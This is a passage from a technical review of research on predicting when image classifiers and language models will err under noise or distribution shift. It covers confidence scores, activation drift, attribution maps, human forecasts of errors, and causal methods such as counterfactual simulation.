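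Part of the shrinkage is arithmetic, because removing the same number of wrong predictions raises accuracy less when accuracy is low. If a classifier is right on 84 of 100 pictures, removing ten wrong predictions raises its accuracy to 84/90, or 93.3 percent, a gain of 9.3 points. If it is right on only 8 of 100, the average accuracy under the strongest sensor noise, removing ten wrong predictions raises its accuracy to 8/90, or 8.9 percent, so even a perfect warning score would gain less than one point.

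Their second measure doesn't depend on a fixed cut of 10 percent. It follows the error rate as the system keeps fewer and fewer predictions, starting from all of them and dropping the least confident first. The score is the area under this curve minus the area for a perfect ranking, so zero is best. For a random ranking and an accuracy of a, the expected score is −a ln(a). This makes it possible to compare confidence with guessing:

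| Condition | Average accuracy | Score of confidence | Score of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 0.148 | 0.35 |
| Clouds, severity 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Clouds, severity 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 |

Confidence clearly became a less reliable warning, but it was still better than guessing under heavy cloud. The last column uses accuracies averaged over the encoders and is an upper limit, so the real advantage may be smaller. An internal warning score would therefore have to outperform confidence under these corruptions, not just guessing.

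The usual confidence corrections helped little. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on clean images, left the satellite encoders' calibration error almost unchanged at severity 3 of the cloud corruption (0.400 before, 0.403 after). A Gaussian-process classifier, which outputs a range of possible functions instead of one, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

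#### Warning scores from activations or maps

Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs in the activations instead. Some existing detectors measure how far a picture's activations are from those of its nearest neighbours in the training data, which does not require a noise-free copy of the picture. However, these detectors find unusual pictures, which a classifier may still label correctly. Lehmann and colleagues leave open whether these signals would make predictions under noise more reliable.

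Attribution maps could also supply a warning score, such as the share of relevance outside the main object or how much the map changes when a little more noise is added. The second score may be unreliable, because Dombrowski and colleagues found that slight noise changed many maps considerably while accuracy hardly fell, so it could flag many correctly classified pictures. The first score requires a way to locate the object, and a noisy background can cause errors in ways the map doesn't show. An analyst who proposes either score should compare its AUROC with that of the classifier's confidence on the same pictures.

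### Which network will be more robust

Accuracy on clean pictures, the most useful predictor in Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, is a strong baseline for choosing between networks, but it doesn't always work. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 encoders by clean accuracy and again by accuracy under each corruption. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of encoder pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

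| Corruption | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds, severity 3 | 0.39 | 70% |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.05 | 53% |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | −0.13 | 44% |

Under sensor noise, the clean ranking predicted the noisy ranking about as well as chance. Average accuracy had fallen to 15 percent at severity 3 and 8 percent at severity 5, so some of the differences between encoders may be accidental. The result is a reason not to choose a network for a noisy sensor by its clean accuracy, but it doesn't show that the ranking would fail under noise mild enough for the classifiers to remain useful.

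#### Small drift is not a sign of robustness

Lehmann and colleagues found that the encoders whose activations changed less under corruption were no more accurate on corrupted pictures, and were more overconfident. They measured the change with CKA, which compares the similarities among pictures before and after corruption. The satellite encoders had an average CKA of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the encoders trained on photographs, so their activations kept more of their original arrangement.

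In each of the 15 combinations of corruption and severity, encoders with a higher CKA tended to have a larger increase in calibration error. The median rank correlation was 0.39, and six of the 15 correlations were statistically significant. All 15 involve the same encoders, so the results aren't independent. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that if the activations barely move, the linear classifier on top receives no signal that would lower its confidence. They note that the encoder Panopticon is an exception, with a high CKA of 0.79 but the smallest share of confident errors with large drift. The two groups of encoders also differ in design and size, so their training data may not explain the difference between them.

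This is compatible with Sabour and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding because the comparisons are different. Within one network, corruptions that cause more drift tend to cause more errors. But the same amount of drift can cause more errors in one network than in another, because each network's output layer responds to different directions. An analyst can therefore use drift to compare corruptions within one network but shouldn't use it to choose between networks.

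#### Whether robust networks have better attribution maps

Adversarially trained networks often have attribution maps that look more sensible to people, with the highlighted pixels on the object. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, call this plausibility. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately a map shows what matters to the network, and a plausible map can be unfaithful.

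Their test of faithfulness adds a scaled copy of the map to the picture in small steps and records how fast accuracy falls. Adding a faithful map should change the pixels that matter most. They wanted to avoid the usual tests, which replace pixels with an average colour, because this produces pictures unlike any in the training data. Two of those tests, one that removes the most important pixels and one that puts them back into a blank picture, gave contradictory results.

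Nielsen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets to compare an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which keeps a range of values for each weight. The Bayesian network consistently scored best with plain gradient maps. But they found no general rule that robust networks have more faithful maps, even when the maps look more plausible.

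A high score on their measure can mean either a more faithful map or a more fragile network. Suppose two linear classifiers have exact gradient maps, and each step towards the decision boundary has the same length. If the boundary is 0.2 away for the first classifier and 0.5 away for the second, a total change of 0.3 makes only the first one err. The test would rate the second classifier's map as less faithful, even though both maps are exact and the classifiers differ only in robustness.

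To test whether explanation maps predict robustness, a researcher would score the maps of many networks on clean images, use the scores to predict how the networks will rank under noise, and only then measure the ranking. Comparing three networks whose training is already known can't test this.

### Whether people foresee the error

An explanation may contain signs that a prediction is wrong without people noticing them. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people anticipate a classifier's mistakes. They used ResNet-50 and three kinds of picture: ordinary ImageNet pictures it labelled correctly, ordinary ones it mislabelled, and "natural adversarial" pictures, which are unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but classifiers confidently get wrong.

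The 160 participants saw 89 pictures and had to guess which of two labels the classifier had given. For a misclassified picture, the options were the true label and the classifier's wrong one. For a correctly classified picture, they were the true label and the class most often confused with it. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, a quarter saw saliency maps, a quarter saw example pictures from both classes, and the rest saw maps and examples together. The published regression coefficients imply the following percentages of right guesses for a typical participant and class:

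| Explanation | Correctly classified | Ordinary errors | Natural adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Without an explanation, people usually assumed that the classifier saw what they saw, so they were nearly always right about its correct labels but much worse than chance at predicting its errors. Maps nearly doubled the share of natural adversarial errors that people predicted, but they still did no better than chance on those images. Examples helped less, and adding them to the maps didn't improve on the maps alone.

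Some of this gain may come from a general loss of trust in the classifier rather than from spotting errors, because people who became more sceptical of every label would also foresee more errors. If the classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 pictures and people guess at the rates the table implies for natural adversarial errors, then without maps they would foresee about 13 errors and wrongly expect an error on about 26 other pictures. With maps, they would foresee about 24 errors and wrongly expect one on about 50 other pictures. A person's warning would therefore be right about one time in three with or without maps.

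Comparing odds gives a similar result. Without maps, the odds that a participant expected an error were about 12 times as high for natural adversarial pictures as for correctly classified ones. With maps, they were about 17 times as high, an improvement that could be due to chance. For ordinary errors, the ratio was about 14 with or without maps. With examples, the ratio for natural adversarial pictures fell to roughly 4, because participants also doubted many correct labels.

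So the maps probably helped mainly by weakening people's assumption that the classifier recognizes images the way they do. That can be useful when missing an error does far more harm than making an unnecessary check. Folke and colleagues suggest that maps work best when the classifier attends to something strange, which would be easy to notice in a natural adversarial picture. Noise may be a harder case, since the map can still cover the bird when the network has misidentified its features. But people can see the noise and may expect errors for that reason alone. A study of noise should therefore include a group that sees the noisy pictures without maps, and should report false alarms as well as correctly predicted errors.

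### Forecasts from patterns that are not causes

A forecast can also be accurate without identifying the cause. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found an example in small transformers that classify strings of brackets (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*).

They trained 270 networks to label strings as valid or invalid. Each valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, and each invalid one had unequal numbers. A network could therefore learn to count the brackets or to check the nesting, since both rules fit the training data. Every network was at least 99 percent accurate on new strings of the same kind. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order, so a network that counts brackets would label them valid and one that checks nesting would label them invalid.

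Li and colleagues looked for the difference inside the networks, using only strings like those in the training data. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that each compute their own weights for mixing information from different positions. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets so far outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Such an excess of closing brackets means the nesting has gone wrong. Among the deeper networks, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly gave the nesting answer on the test strings. However, only 68 percent of the networks that gave this answer had such a head.

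They also tried to identify the nesting networks among those not used to build the predictor. The table shows the AUROC for two ways of splitting the networks into fitting and testing sets.

| Information used | Random split | Training settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting-related head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

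The settings were the number of layers, the number of heads, and weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. In the random split, these settings predicted the rule better than anything inside the networks. When the test networks had a new combination of layers and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the attention patterns still had some predictive value. A reader who saw only the first column would have concluded that looking inside the networks was pointless, and one who didn't see the last row would have overrated the attention patterns.

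#### What happened when they removed the patterns

Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removed the patterns. Networks with one type of nesting-related head became worse at the nesting rule, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. Networks with the other, far more common type became better at it, so those heads interfered with the rule even though their presence predicted it. In a second experiment, with 79 language models that turn statements into questions, the presence of a similar kind of head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.76, but removing the heads had almost no effect.

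The effect of removal also depended on the input. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by only 0.6 percent on average, but on the test strings it often changed a great deal. Li and colleagues think the networks may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar data. Likewise, switching off a filter in an image classifier may make a difference on noisy pictures even if it makes none on clean ones.

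The study can't show that the same approach would work for images, because its networks were tiny and most followed one of a few clear rules, whereas robustness to noise varies by degrees. Li and colleagues also needed a large population of trained networks, which someone with a single deployed classifier doesn't have. To test the approach on images, researchers would train many networks to nearly equal clean accuracy, as Woerl and colleagues did with 30 copies of ResNet-18. They would measure the networks' internals on clean images only, use some of the networks to build a forecast of robustness, and test it on the others with new kinds of noise.

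### Forecasts from causal features

Unlike Li and colleagues, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, took one language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted which of its answers would be wrong after a change to the prompts that didn't alter the task. They found that activations with a known causal role gave the best predictions.

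Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. On familiar prompts, find the part of the activations that holds an intermediate result the model needs. In a task about whether a price lies between two limits, this could be whether the price is above the lower limit. Activation patching confirms that the part has this role.
2. Run a new prompt and save the same part of its activations.
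3. Insert the saved part into runs of other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Check whether these runs now give the answers implied by the model's answer to the new prompt. The more often they do, the more likely that answer is to be right.

The method thus tests whether the model reached its answer in the usual way. Huang and colleagues compared the method with the model's confidence and with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table below gives the AUROCs for four of their ten changes. The confidence column shows the best result from several versions of that measure.

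| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Identifying a person, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. The probe's results on the price task show why a test should include unfamiliar conditions. Its AUROC was 0.96 with familiar prompts but fell to 0.63 when only the currency format changed, apparently because it had learned signs of error specific to the familiar prompts. A probe trained to recognise failures under Gaussian noise could have the same weakness when images contain fog or compression damage instead.

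The advantage was largest where researchers already knew how the model solves the task. For exam questions on mixed subjects, where they knew little, confidence did slightly better on familiar prompts (AUROC 0.81 against 0.79). The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the AUROCs don't show how many false alarms to expect in normal use.

These findings don't contradict those of Li and colleagues. A sign that distinguishes one network from another can be a by-product of how they were trained, whether or not the networks use it. Looking at the activations that produce a single network's answers helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

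Counterfactual simulation would be valuable for image classifiers because it doesn't need a clean copy of the noisy picture. An analyst could save the suspected activations from a noisy picture and insert them into runs of other, clean pictures that the classifier labels correctly. If the insertions didn't shift the classifier's output towards the label it gave the noisy picture, that label would be suspect. Identifying which activations to save is hard. A classifier with 1,000 classes may use different activations for each class, and Żukowska and colleagues showed that even the circuit found for one class depends partly on the choice of pictures. Noise also damages the evidence in the picture, whereas a new currency format leaves every number in the prompt readable. A network could therefore process damaged evidence in its usual way and still arrive at the wrong label, and this check wouldn't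 detect the error.
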